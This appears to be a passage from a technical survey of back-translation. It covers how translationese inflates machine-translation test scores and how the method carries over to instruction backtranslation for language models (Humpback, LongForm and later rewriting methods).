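A large language model can supply a much better starting point. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained to predict internet text. They worked in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-3 to translate about 1,000 sentences from English to French and as many from French to English, without showing it any examples.
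2. They put three of these translations at a time into the prompt of a smaller model as examples, and had it translate four million sentences in each direction.
3. They removed the examples from the prompts and trained the smaller model on its own translations. They then reversed every pair and trained on those, so that the real sentence became the output.
4. They ran 40 rounds of back-translation. In each, the model translated a million sentences in each direction and trained on the reversed pairs.

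GPT-3's translations thus took the place of the seed data. The table follows a model with 1.3 billion weights.

| BLEU | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with GPT-3's translations | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| Trained on its own translations | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| Trained on the reversed pairs | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| After 40 rounds | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| After 40 rounds, with human translations as the first examples | 39.4 | 35.0 |

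Replacing GPT-3's examples with human ones made almost no difference to the final results. A mid-sized model that started from three human translations did as well as one that drew on about two thousand. When GPT-3 generated the four million translations and Han and colleagues added web text to the back-translation stage, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 42.1 BLEU on English–French, a record for unsupervised translation at the time. GPT-3 scored about 30 when prompted with its own translations.

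English–French translation improved sharply when the real French moved to the output side. The GPT-3 models were trained mostly on English and wrote it better than French, so their fairly good English translations became useful inputs for learning to write French. Han and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but were "merely misaligned rather than deficient". This is close to Huang and colleagues' idea that a model may hold knowledge it rarely expresses, but here human sentences elicited that knowledge without any score for the model's answers.

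One result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, scored 0.6 on English–French after the first stage of the third step, worse than earlier systems had scored with word-by-word substitution. Its scores fluctuated between rounds but eventually reached 30.5, so a low first score doesn't always mean a bad start. Pretraining had probably taught this model a good deal about French that its early translations didn't show, whereas Kim and colleagues' weak model had seen 10,000 sentences and had learned little that further training could bring out.

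Han and colleagues' results have substantial caveats. They tested only one pair of related, well-documented languages. Although their procedure added no translation pairs by hand, they acknowledge that GPT-3's training text almost certainly included natural examples of English–French translation. An earlier check had found virtually none of the test sentences in that text.

They also found that too much noise hurts. The models wrote their translations with a setting that strongly favoured likelier words. Unrestricted sampling during the first reversal lowered a mid-sized model's English–French score from about 35 to 28. Edunov and colleagues had likewise found that sampling hurts when the reverse model is weak.

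### Round trips between questions and answers

Han and colleagues suggest that their method could work for any task that one model can learn in both the forward and inverse directions. Xia and colleagues had already listed pairs of such tasks, including answering questions and generating them. A language model could then receive a reward when a person, or another copy of the model, could reconstruct the question from its answer.

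The information argument applies more strongly here than in translation, because a good answer usually discards most of the question. "Paris" is a complete answer to "What is the capital of France?", but it fits thousands of other questions, so its reconstruction reward is low. The false answer "The capital of France, which you ask about, is Lyon" gets a much higher reward because it repeats the question. To use the round trip safely, a developer would need another check on whether the answer is true, with enough weight to overcome this advantage.

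The loop is still useful without the reward if the outputs in the training pairs are human text. In all 40 of Han and colleagues' rounds, the model generated only the inputs, as in Li and colleagues' method.

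## Translationese and inflated test scores

Most of the evidence for back-translation so far consists of BLEU scores on news sentences, and for several years half of those sentences suited the method unusually well. The sentences come from a yearly news translation competition held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). From 2014 to 2018, the organisers took about 1,500 sentences from English news sites and about 1,500 from sites in another language, such as German. They had people translate each set into the other language, then combined the results. The same 3,000 pairs could then test systems translating in either direction, which halved the cost.

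In the English–German test, the direct portion consists of pairs originally written in English, so the human translator worked in the same direction as the system. The reverse portion consists of pairs originally written in German. For these, the system translates English that a person had translated from German, and BLEU compares its output with the German journalist's original words. Users mostly need direct translation, since few people want to translate a text back into its original language.

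Translationese is the style that distinguishes translated text from text first written in the same language. According to Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, translators tend to simplify, choose more standard wording, spell out what the original left implicit, and carry over some habits of the source language. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, measured the simplification in a Chinese–English test by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. In samples of about 22,300 words, the ratio was 0.193 for original Chinese and 0.171 for Chinese translated from English.

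### Which test pairs resemble which training pairs

Synthetic training pairs and test pairs for English–German translation differ in which side holds original text:

| Type of pair | English side | German side |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translated training pair | Machine translation from German | Original German |
| Reverse test pair | Human translation from German | Original German |
| Forward-translated training pair | Original English | Machine translation from English |
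| Direct test pair | Original English | Human translation from English |

The reverse portion therefore resembles back-translated data, and the direct portion resembles forward-translated data, in subject as well as style. A German newspaper covers German politics, so both a back-translated pair and a reverse test pair are likely to mention it. Bogoychev and Sennrich give the example of French-language news about local elections in Quebec. The English articles in the tests would rarely cover those elections, since they mostly report American and international news.

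They tried to separate the two kinds of resemblance by taking English news that a person had translated into French and machine-translating it back into English. The result had the subjects of English news and the style of translated text. They then measured its perplexity under two language models, one trained on original English news and the other on machine translations of French news. If only subject mattered, the first model should have found the text more predictable, and if only style did, the second should have. The perplexities were 98.0 and 99.7, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

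### A gain that comes from half the test

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, measured how much of the gain from back-translation depends on the reverse portion of the test set. They compared two English–German systems on 500 direct and 500 reverse sentences. One system was trained only on real pairs, and the other was also trained on the back-translated sentences from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*.

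On the reverse portion, back-translation raised BLEU from 31.3 to 38.9. On the direct portion, BLEU fell from 33.7 to 32.3. Anyone who averaged the two portions would report an improvement from 32.5 to 35.6, a gain of 3.1 points. The reverse portion contributes 3.8 points to that average and the direct portion takes away 0.7, so the whole gain comes from sentences of a kind that users rarely need to translate. (BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the score for the pooled sentences would differ a little.)

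Professional translators rated the English–German system higher with back-translation even on the direct portion of the test, although these scores alone suggest that back-translation mainly teaches a system to do well on the other half. The translators rated the output from 1 to 100 for correctness and completeness. They saw the source sentence but did not know which system had produced the output. The researchers standardised each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero is an average rating. On this scale, the system's rating on the direct portion rose from −0.18 to −0.05. The table shows how much back-translation changed each measure in the four directions the researchers tested.

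| | BLEU, direct | BLEU, reverse | Human rating, direct | Human rating, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English–Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

The translators preferred the system trained with back-translation on both portions in all four directions, and each difference was statistically significant. Back-translation raised their ratings more on the direct portion, where BLEU showed almost no gain or a loss. Three of the four researchers had run the 2018 experiments on large-scale back-translation, so they had a stake in the result, but the translators did not know which system was which.

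The same disagreement appeared in the 2018 WMT competition, which was not set up to produce it. Facebook's English–German system, which relied on large-scale back-translation, had the highest BLEU score of 16 systems on the reverse portion (46.1) and the tenth highest on the direct portion (45.8). Human judges ranked it first overall.

### Changing one side at a time

The large BLEU gains on the reverse portion have two possible explanations. A system that uses back-translation is trained on translated input, so it might do better when the test sentence is itself a translation. Alternatively, the advantage might come from the reference translation.

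Edunov and colleagues tested the first explanation with double translation. Professional translators translated the original English sentences of the direct portion into German, and translators then translated the German back into English. Each sentence then had an original and a translated English version, with the same German reference. Any difference in score between the two versions comes from the input, because the subject and the reference are the same.

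Both systems scored much higher on the translated English, with BLEU rising from 33.7 to 39.7 without back-translation and from 32.3 to 39.2 with it. The system trained with back-translation gained more in all four directions, but by less than a point, while its advantage on the reverse portion was 5.7 to 10.1 points. Training on translated input therefore explains very little of that advantage.

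The researchers also varied the reference while keeping the systems' output the same. For the reverse portion, translators translated the English sentences back into German, which gave a second German reference written in translationese.

| BLEU on the reverse portion | Original reference, without and with back-translation | Translated reference, without and with back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 31.3 → 38.9 | 39.5 → 41.8 |
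| German–English | 43.0 → 48.7 | 63.6 → 61.2 |
| English–Russian | 40.5 → 50.6 | 49.5 → 50.4 |
| Russian–English | 31.8 → 40.3 | 44.4 → 38.7 |

With the translated reference, the BLEU gain from back-translation shrank from 7.6 points to 2.3 for English–German. For Russian–English, a gain of 8.5 points became a loss of 5.7, though the translations being scored were the same. The effect of back-translation on BLEU therefore depended heavily on whether the reference was original or translated text, and every reference in the direct portion is a translation.

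A further experiment suggests why. The researchers translated 76 million English sentences with each English–German system, trained a language model on each system's output, and measured how well the two models predicted human-written German. On German that people had translated from English, the perplexities were nearly equal, at 37.2 without back-translation and 36.8 with it. On original German, they were 82.2 and 57.4. Back-translation made the system's output much more like original German but barely more like translated German. BLEU with a translated reference measures only similarity to translated German. Native speakers compared about 100 pairs of translations without seeing the source. They judged the back-translation system's version more fluent in 50 pairs and the other system's in 33, and rated the rest as draws.

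This changes how to read Marie and colleagues' finding that untagged back-translation lowers BLEU on original text. BLEU could fall by a point or two even if the translations improved. But Edunov and colleagues examined losses of at most 2.6 points, so their result gives no reason to dismiss the 12-point drop on English–French, especially since tagging the back-translated text reversed it.

### Better translations with lower scores

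Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) found the same mismatch by deliberately changing the style of the output. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, they trained a program to rewrite machine-translated German so that it sounded more natural. To train it, they translated millions of German news sentences into English and back, then had the program learn to recover the originals from the round-trip versions. When a translation system rendered "Obama receives Netanyahu" with *erhält*, the German verb for receiving a parcel, the program replaced it with *empfängt*, the verb for receiving a guest.

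They applied the program to the output of a system trained only on real pairs. On the direct portion of the 2016 test, BLEU fell from 38.2 to 32.2, but raters' average fluency score rose from 4.49 to 4.59 out of 5, and the share of translations they judged accurate rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On the reverse portion, BLEU rose by about as much as it had fallen on the direct portion. The gains in human ratings were small, and when the program rewrote a stronger system's output, fluency on the direct portion barely changed. Still, a 6-point fall in BLEU would normally mean much worse translations, and the raters did not judge these much worse.

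*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* shows that a developer can exploit the mismatch. Tags marking original French text let one network write either natural French or translationese on request. On the direct portion of an English–French test, the translationese setting scored 44.6 BLEU and the natural setting 41.5. Raters found the natural version more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and the translationese version in 24.2%, and called the rest equal. They often disagreed, so the preference is modest. Still, the change in style added about three BLEU points without making the translations better.

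Bogoychev and Sennrich found a similar reversal when they compared forward translation with back-translation. In all six years of French–English tests, the forward-translated system beat the back-translated one on the direct portion and lost to it on the reverse portion. In 2012, for example, it scored 38.3 against 34.6 on the direct portion and 33.0 against 39.0 on the reverse portion. This would be expected if systems score higher on test pairs that resemble their training pairs. A developer who relied only on BLEU scores from the direct portion would have chosen the forward-translated system, although human raters found its output the least fluent on both portions.

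### The human-parity dispute

Translated source text also distorts evaluation by human judges, and this was central to a dispute about whether machines had caught up with human translators. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English system, which used dual learning, had reached human parity on news. It defined parity as no significant difference between human judges' quality scores for the system's translations and for human translations. But about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English.

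Toral and colleagues had five bilingual people, two of them professional translators, rank Microsoft's output against a human translation and Google's output. For sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For sentences first written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher (out of 100) on Chinese text translated from English than on text first written in Chinese, while the human translations scored only slightly higher.

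Translated Chinese was easier for the machine to translate, while professional translators could already handle the harder original text. Mixing the two kinds of sentence therefore narrowed the gap between human and machine. Toral and colleagues also showed the raters neighbouring sentences, whereas Microsoft had presented each sentence alone. The professional translators among the raters saw a wider gap than the other raters did.

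Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) also point out, in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, that Microsoft's evaluation had more than 1,600 ratings for each system but covered only 181 different sentences. A claim of parity rests on finding no difference, and a small sample will often miss one that exists. Graham and colleagues calculate that a standard test would detect a certain small difference 8% of the time with 55 examples and 81% of the time with about 1,500.

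They therefore repeated the comparison with direct sentences only, about 900 for each system, and showed raters the surrounding text. The human translation averaged 80.3 out of 100 and Microsoft's 76.5, a significant difference. They conclude only that this system had not matched human translators on this test of Chinese–English news.

Zhang and Toral had already examined how common the problem was across 17 translation directions and three years of WMT competitions. The best system for each direction generally received higher human ratings on the reverse portion than on the direct one. The difference was small or absent for Russian–English, but the best English–Turkish system in 2017 scored about 40 on the direct portion and 65 on the reverse portion. The effect was larger where translation quality was poorer and did not depend on how closely related the languages were.

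The two portions contain different sentences, so the reverse sentences might cover easier subjects. Edunov and colleagues' double translations control for this by keeping the content the same. Their translators also gave higher ratings when the input was translated text. For the English–German system without back-translation, the average rating rose from −0.18 to −0.05.

Rankings also changed, although most systems stayed close to their original places. In 2016, one Russian–English system built from hand-written rules rose from fifth place to a tie for first when only the direct portion was counted. Graham and colleagues found that BLEU rankings were less stable than human ones. The lowest correlation they report between systems' scores on the two portions was 0.106 for BLEU and 0.703 for human ratings.

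In 2019, the WMT organisers dropped the reverse portion from their news tests. This removed the artificially easy input, but BLEU then compared output only with translated references, so it did not reward the natural wording that back-translation encourages. That year, a system that relied on large-scale back-translation came first in the human evaluation and eighth by BLEU. Freitag and colleagues had recommended reporting the portions separately instead. Edunov and colleagues suggest adding a fluency score from a language model. That model has to be trained on different text from the text used for back-translation, or it could score the system highly just for repeating wording from their shared training text.

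### Translated instructions and translated exams

Edunov and colleagues' English–German scores show how a test can overstate a gain when the process that produced the training data also produced part of the test. Let *r* be the share of the test that comes from that process. The measured gain is then roughly

$$g_{\text{test}} = (1-r)\,g_{\text{direct}} + r\,g_{\text{reverse}}$$

A user who translates only original text gets the direct gain, so the test overstates the benefit by *r* times the difference between the gains on the two portions. In BLEU, that is half of 9.0, or 4.5 points. In the human ratings, there is almost no overstatement, because translators saw similar gains on both portions. The size of the error thus depends on how much resemblance to the training data raises the score.

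The same problem can arise when developers adapt language models to other languages. Writing instructions and answers in each language is expensive, so many developers machine-translate English ones. Many benchmarks for these languages are also translated from English. An exam written for American students still covers American topics after translation into Chinese, so a model trained on translated American questions may do well on it without learning much about China.

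Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared native and translated training data in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The native data consisted of 423 to 3,944 examples per language, with questions and answers written by volunteers in their own language. The translated data consisted of the same number of English examples, translated by Google Translate or the language model Command R. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on each set.

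Models trained on the volunteers' data usually did better than models trained on translated data on tests first written in Russian or Chinese. They also did better on XQuAD, a translated test of finding answers in a passage. The advantage disappeared on translated school mathematics problems and on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A developer who used only the last two tests would conclude that translated training data was good enough.

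This is weaker evidence of inflation than the translation results. The translated tests mostly hid the difference between the two kinds of training data instead of reversing it, and XQuAD did not hide it at all. Mathematics problems may also depend little on who wrote the training questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that test format matters too, because the advantage grew with the model's overall performance mainly on tasks where it had to write an answer. However, they cite earlier studies in which translated training data raised scores on translated tests.

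They also tested whether translation errors or missing knowledge did more harm by translating the volunteers' Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which added translation errors but kept the original topics. Models trained on these round-trip examples did better than models trained on examples translated from English. The topics therefore seem to matter more than the translation errors, which is a reason to collect at least some data from people who speak the language. A lower learning rate, or training on several languages at once, closed the gap on structured tests but not on tasks that required writing.

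The study also used language models as judges to score answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to translated questions, the volunteers' data had a clear advantage. With Command R+, the advantage was slight and appeared only for the larger models. With untranslated questions, it disappeared under either judge. Chen and colleagues chose judges that had not translated the training data, but Command R+ comes from the same company as Command R, which had. They also couldn't check whether either judge had been trained on translated instructions. A judge may reward answers that resemble its own training data, so the same uncertainty applies whenever one model grades another, as GPT-4 did for the instruction backtranslation model.

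Translation tests have become training data. Developers fine-tuned ALMA, a family of language models specialised in translation, on earlier WMT test sets and similar collections. For *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators mark the unnatural passages in 500 examples sampled from this data. These passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. One error was translating a German phrase as "gain more quality of life" instead of "improve the quality of life".

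The researchers argue that fine-tuning taught the models to treat translation as a word-for-word task, even though they had already been trained on vast amounts of natural text. Results from GPT-4 give some support for this. The experts found substantial translationese in 43% of its translations, but in only 25% after it had polished its own output. Prompting it for natural wording did not reliably help.

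Polishing the human translations in the training data, or using a pretrained language model to filter out the unnatural ones, improved the results. One measure of naturalness was perplexity under a language model, which almost automatically favours the filtered data if the filter uses a similar model. The human ratings are better evidence that the translations improved.

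## Instruction backtranslation for language models

Instruction backtranslation applies back-translation to language models. A model reads a human-written text and generates an instruction that the text could answer. Li and colleagues named the method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* and called the assistant they trained with it Humpback.

They began with LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and worked in five steps:

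1. They took 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They kept only English opening exchanges with the top rank.
2. They fine-tuned the base model on the reversed pairs, so that it learned to predict an instruction from an answer. This backward model does the job of the reverse model in translation.
3. They cut web pages into 502,133 passages of 600 to 3,000 characters, each consisting of the text under one heading. The backward model wrote an instruction for every passage.
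4. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on the seed pairs in the usual direction. This model rated the candidate pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the best.
5. They fine-tuned the base model on the seed pairs and the kept pairs together, used the improved model to rate the candidates again, and trained the final model on the seed pairs and the new selection.

Humpback's second round changes only which candidate pairs are selected. Its instructions all come from the first backward model, whereas Hoang and colleagues' repeated back-translation replaced the machine-made inputs in every round. The final selection had 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the candidates.

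The 65-billion-parameter version of Humpback had a win rate of 83.7% against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. LIMA, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 hand-picked examples, had a win rate of 62.7%. Guanaco, which used 9,000 examples from the same collection as Humpback's seed data, reached 71.8%. A later Humpback, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, reached 87.9%, below the 92.7% of Meta's assistant, Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on 1.4 million human-annotated examples.

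### LongForm

Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, called reverse instructions, at about the same time in *LongForm*. They showed text-davinci-003 each of 10,000 web texts and 5,000 Wikipedia extracts and asked what instruction the text could answer. To keep the web texts varied, they grouped a large collection into 10,000 clusters and took the most central text from each. They also added a requested length, such as "Respond in D sentences", to 30% of the instructions. Annotators judged 97 of 100 sampled instructions relevant to their texts.

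LongForm is not strictly self-alignment, because a more capable model wrote the instructions. Humans wrote the answers, and Köksal and colleagues did not filter the pairs by quality after generating them. They added 12,739 examples from other sources, including questions and answers from Stack Exchange, how-to guides from WikiHow, and existing language tasks with long outputs.

They tested the models on writing recipes, answering questions at length and writing short stories, and scored the results with METEOR, which, like BLEU, measures the overlap between a model's text and a human reference. A LLaMA model trained on all their data scored 19.7, and the same model trained on Alpaca's wholly machine-written data scored 14.6. With the existing language tasks alone, the model scored 13.6. Adding Stack Exchange and WikiHow raised this to 18.6, and adding the reverse instructions instead raised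 it to 19.9. Using both gave no further gain. The 15,000 machine-made instructions therefore improved the score at least as much as the 6,880 pairs from question-and-answer sites, though there were twice as many of them.

METEOR gives higher scores to text that resembles published writing, which also makes up LongForm's training data. Translation tests had the same problem when their reference translations resembled the back-translated data. This is relevant to a later test, described below, in which the method did much worse.

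### Where the comparison with translation fails

As in back-translation, people wrote the outputs, so the backward model's mistakes affected only the instructions. Some instructions were odd. One web passage described the programmes that a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching recommends to its clients, and the backward model wrote a request from the company's owner asking what to put in materials for parents. The passage works as a reply, but hardly any user will ask that question.

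The target-language text was new to the neural translation systems, whereas LLaMA had already learned from an enormous amount of web text during pretraining. In this respect LLaMA was closer to the phrase-based systems, which gained much less from back-translation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the Humpback with 65 billion weights scored 59.0% without examples in its prompt, and its base model scored 54.8%. But the base model scored 63.4% with five worked examples in its prompt, so much of the improvement may have come from making its existing knowledge easier to use. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated instruction data about the humanities and social sciences and found that most scores on knowledge tests levelled off after about 23,000 examples. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to follow instructions and adds few new facts.

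Web pages also aren't written in the style of an assistant's replies. Translation researchers didn't have this problem, because a German newspaper sentence already reads as a German translation should, and they could use nearly all the German text they had. Li and colleagues' rating scale gives only 3 out of 5 to an answer that is complete and helpful but reads like a blog post or web page. An answer must appear to come from an AI assistant to score 4 or 5. The method therefore keeps only the small part of the human-written text that reads most like an assistant's reply.

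The last difference is that an English sentence fixes nearly all the meaning of its German translation, while an instruction fixes very little of its answer. One text can also answer many instructions. Li and colleagues give the example of a passage on the history of three diamond cuts, with the date and inventor of the Asscher cut and a note that jewellers standardised the emerald cut in the 1940s. The backward model wrote, "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." A question about Joseph Asscher or a request for an article on antique rings would have fitted about as well. A user who asks for a list wants three names, but a student trained on this pair learns to answer with several paragraphs.

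In translation, a reverse model that leaves out "yesterday" can teach the student to add details that the source doesn't mention. Instruction backtranslation should be prone to the same fault, because the instruction leaves out nearly every detail in the answer. Köksal and colleagues found this fault when they examined their data. News articles and similar texts contain so much detail that LongForm models could give long answers to simple questions, though they report that this was infrequent.

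A more serious risk is that the student learns to state facts it doesn't know. In a back-translated pair, the English sentence supplies most of the content, and the German sentence teaches the student how to express it. But when an instruction asks about the Asscher cut and the answer gives the year 1902, a model that has never seen that date has no basis for producing it. Enough such pairs could teach it to produce plausible dates in general. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises this possibility and suggests checking whether the information in an answer overlaps with what the model already knows. The main argument for back-translation in machine translation was that it adds new information on the output side, but in a question-and-answer pair this can do harm.

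### Seed data and web data together

Li and colleagues compared training on the web pairs alone with training on the seed pairs. Training on more unselected web pairs did not improve the model. Training on more selected pairs did, but they did not outperform the seed data. Training on both the web and seed pairs gave a large improvement over training on either alone.

This resembles Caswell and colleagues' English–German results, in which training on real and back-translated pairs together worked better than training on either alone, once tags marked the synthetic pairs. The reasons probably differ. In translation, the real pairs corrected the literal style that the student model had picked up from machine-translated English. In Humpback, the model learned from the seed pairs how an assistant's reply sounds, while the web pairs covered more kinds of request. The seed data had many essays,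 scripts, stories and computer programs, and the web data added articles, recipes and product descriptions.

Adding the web pairs turned a loss or draw against text-davinci-003 into a win on 41 of 251 test prompts. Thirty of the 41 were requests for information or advice, which is common on web pages, and only three involved reasoning. One of the paper's examples of better mathematical reasoning is a question about the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course in 45 minutes. The correct answer is 8 miles per hour. The model trained on seed data alone answered 4, and the model with web data answered 13.33. The second model got the distance right, but its answer was further from the correct one, so the example is not evidence that web text improved the model's arithmetic.

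The web also lacks good answers to some requests. Humpback failed when users asked for ASCII art of a cat, a sentence whose words all begin with Y, or letters that would print as a picture on a Braille printer. Li and colleagues suggest using more web text or sampling rare kinds of text more heavily.

### The borrowed tags

Li and colleagues adapted the tags that Caswell and colleagues had used for back-translated sentences. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to the seed pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to the web pairs. They then measured the trained model's win rate with different sentences added to the user's prompt.

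| Added during training | Added to test prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A different sentence for each source | Both sentences | 66.5% ± 3.0 |
| A different sentence for each source | The seed sentence | 62.7% ± 3.1 |
| A different sentence for each source | Nothing | 62.7% ± 3.1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 60.0% ± 3.1 |

The best result is 6.5 points above the model without tags. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is

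$$\sqrt{3.04^2 + 3.09^2} \approx 4.3$$

so the difference is 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The size of the errors implies roughly 250 test prompts, so the tags made a difference on about 16 of them. A comparison of the two models prompt by prompt might be more sensitive, but Li and colleagues give only the separate rates. They also tried three ways of prompting the tagged model, and the largest of three noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

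The pattern doesn't fit the theory of tagging well either. In translation, the student did best when the test sentence looked like real data. The equivalent here is adding only the seed sentence, but that gave 62.7%, less than one standard error above the untagged model. The model did best with both sentences added, a combination it had never seen during training.

One possible explanation is that the sentences have meaning, whereas Caswell and colleagues' tag was an arbitrary symbol. A language model can follow a request to answer like an assistant and draw on knowledge from the web, so some or all of the gain may come from a better prompt. Nguyen and colleagues later used the same training sentences, but their results don't settle the question because they tested each model with two prompts and reported the higher win rate.

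### Rewriting the web text

Nguyen and colleagues dealt with the style of web pages by having a model rewrite them, a method they called back-and-forth translation. It follows Humpback's steps with the same 3,200 seed pairs and adds one in which Llama 2 Chat receives the instruction and the web text and writes an improved answer. They prompted the model to copy the original where possible and to try not to add facts.

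They fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several versions of the data. The table shows each model's win rate against text-davinci-003 and its result on a later version of the same test, which uses a much stronger opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Answers in the training data | Pairs | Win rate | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4% | 16.7% |
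| Web text, rewritten without filtering | 51,200 | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% | 16.7% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat's own answers to the same instructions | 25,600 | 87.6% | 17.8% |

On the original test, rewriting helped more than filtering, and a model trained on rewritten answers beat one trained on answers that Llama 2 Chat produced without the web text by 2.6 points. On the later test, that lead shrank to 0.1 points. Nguyen and colleagues consider the later results too close to rank the methods, and they note that the length correction may favour models trained on GPT-4's output. Still, the benefit of rewriting may have come largely from features that the first judge scored highly.

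Rewriting preserves some information from the web text. One instruction asked when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe. The web text gave November 1990, and the rewritten answer kept that date. Llama 2 Chat, answering without the text, wrote 1971 and described a recording that had won a Grammy. The researchers also measured the similarity between collections of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's own answers scored 0.03 against the web text and 0.34 against the rewritten answers, while two samples of its own answers scored 0.96 against each other. The rewritten answers therefore lie between the web text and the model's own answers.

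But the rewriter also introduces errors into the responses that the student learns to write. One top-rated web text was a single sentence announcing that Apple had bought the music app Shazam. The rewriter turned it into a full press release with quotations from the chief executives of both companies, although the original quoted nobody and the prompt discouraged new facts. In back-translation, machine-generated errors like these would appear only in the student's input.

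The answers also became less varied. A program that tags topics and intentions assigned an average of 8.3 tags to the filtered web texts and 6.6 to the rewritten versions. Several datasets of answers from GPT models averaged fewer, between 4.4 and 5.2. The loss is modest, but Edunov and colleagues found the opposite effect in translation, where back-translation made the system's output more like original German.

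The method depends on a strong assistant. Win rates were lower when Nguyen and colleagues used a smaller Llama 2 Chat as the rewriter, or a Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on the seed data. Llama 2 Chat was trained on human annotation that Meta paid for, so the improvement is partly distillation. The original argument for back-translation was that the output is human writing and contains information the model lacks. Rewritten output is no longer human writing, but it keeps some of that information.

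### How later methods write the answer

Several later studies found that unedited web text makes poor answers. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making training pairs from the same web pages with the same larger model. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 100,000 pairs from each method. The model's average score on four instruction-following tests was 7.3 before fine-tuning, 13.7 after ordinary instruction backtranslation and 28.2 after their own method. For a third of their pairs, the larger model wrote an instruction for the web text, drafted an answer without access to the text, and then revised the draft using it. For the rest, the instruction included the web text and a request to rewrite it.

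The comparison therefore changes more than the answers. In a separate test with a different generating model, leaving out the revision step lowered the average only from 28.4 to 27.9. Most of the benefit on these tests seems to come from having a capable model write the answers, and little from the facts on the page, although revision affects a third of the pairs and so could hardly have made a large difference.

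Peng and colleagues reran LongForm's method on their own documents, with a Qwen3 model writing the instructions. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen3 base model on the results, its average score over 16 benchmarks fell from 50.7 to 37.6. An older Llama base model's average rose slightly, from 34.4 to 37.0. These runs used no seed pairs, which Li and colleagues had found important, and LongForm was a rival to the researchers' own method. Differences between the tests probably also explain part of the striking contrast with LongForm's good METEOR scores. Many of the newer benchmarks reward exact compliance with instructions or use a language model as the judge, and neither kind of scoring favours text for resembling a human web page.

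Their own method has the model write longer, more specific instructions that state a text's subject, length, structure and main points, often with a fictional person making the request. These details leave less of the answer open than a short instruction would. The model then answers each instruction without seeing the document, and a checker discards the pair if the answer differs too much from the document. Like other round-trip checks, this one is easier to pass if the instruction gives away the answer. The average instruction is 253 tokens long, so the student practises expanding a detailed brief, while many real users type a single line.

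Finally, the model writes the training answer given both the instruction and the document. This raised the benchmark average to 57.8, from 55.2 for answers written without the document. The model also copied more from the document. The longest passage an answer shared with it was on average about twice as long as in answers written without it, although the share of four-word sequences in common rose only from about 25% to 27%. Here the human text supplies facts, tone and some of the wording for a machine-written answer.

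In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) kept human text in the answers. They turned about 18 million questions and requests from real users into templates, such as a question with the name of a city left blank, and matched each document with six templates that it could answer. A small model filled in the blanks and copied out the relevant parts of the document. It could add a few words to make the answer more direct, but at least 80% of each answer had to come from the document. A judge model then removed weak pairs, leaving about three per document on average.

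This deals with two of the mismatches. A document that answers several questions is split into several pairs, each matching one question with the part that answers it, and the form of the questions comes from real users instead of a backward model. Patel and colleagues used the pairs for pretraining, where a model is supposed to learn new facts. They report that models trained this way gave better answers on three benchmarks than models trained on the same amount of ordinary web text.

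Other work has extended the method. *AIR* (2025) uses it to produce more complex instructions, and *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) drops the seed pairs and has a question-writing model and an answering model train each other through round trips. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts Li and colleagues' rating scale into a prompt for writing a generic user question to fit a given document. The top of the scale requires text that sounds like an assistant, so a blog post can fall short even when the question makes it relevant.

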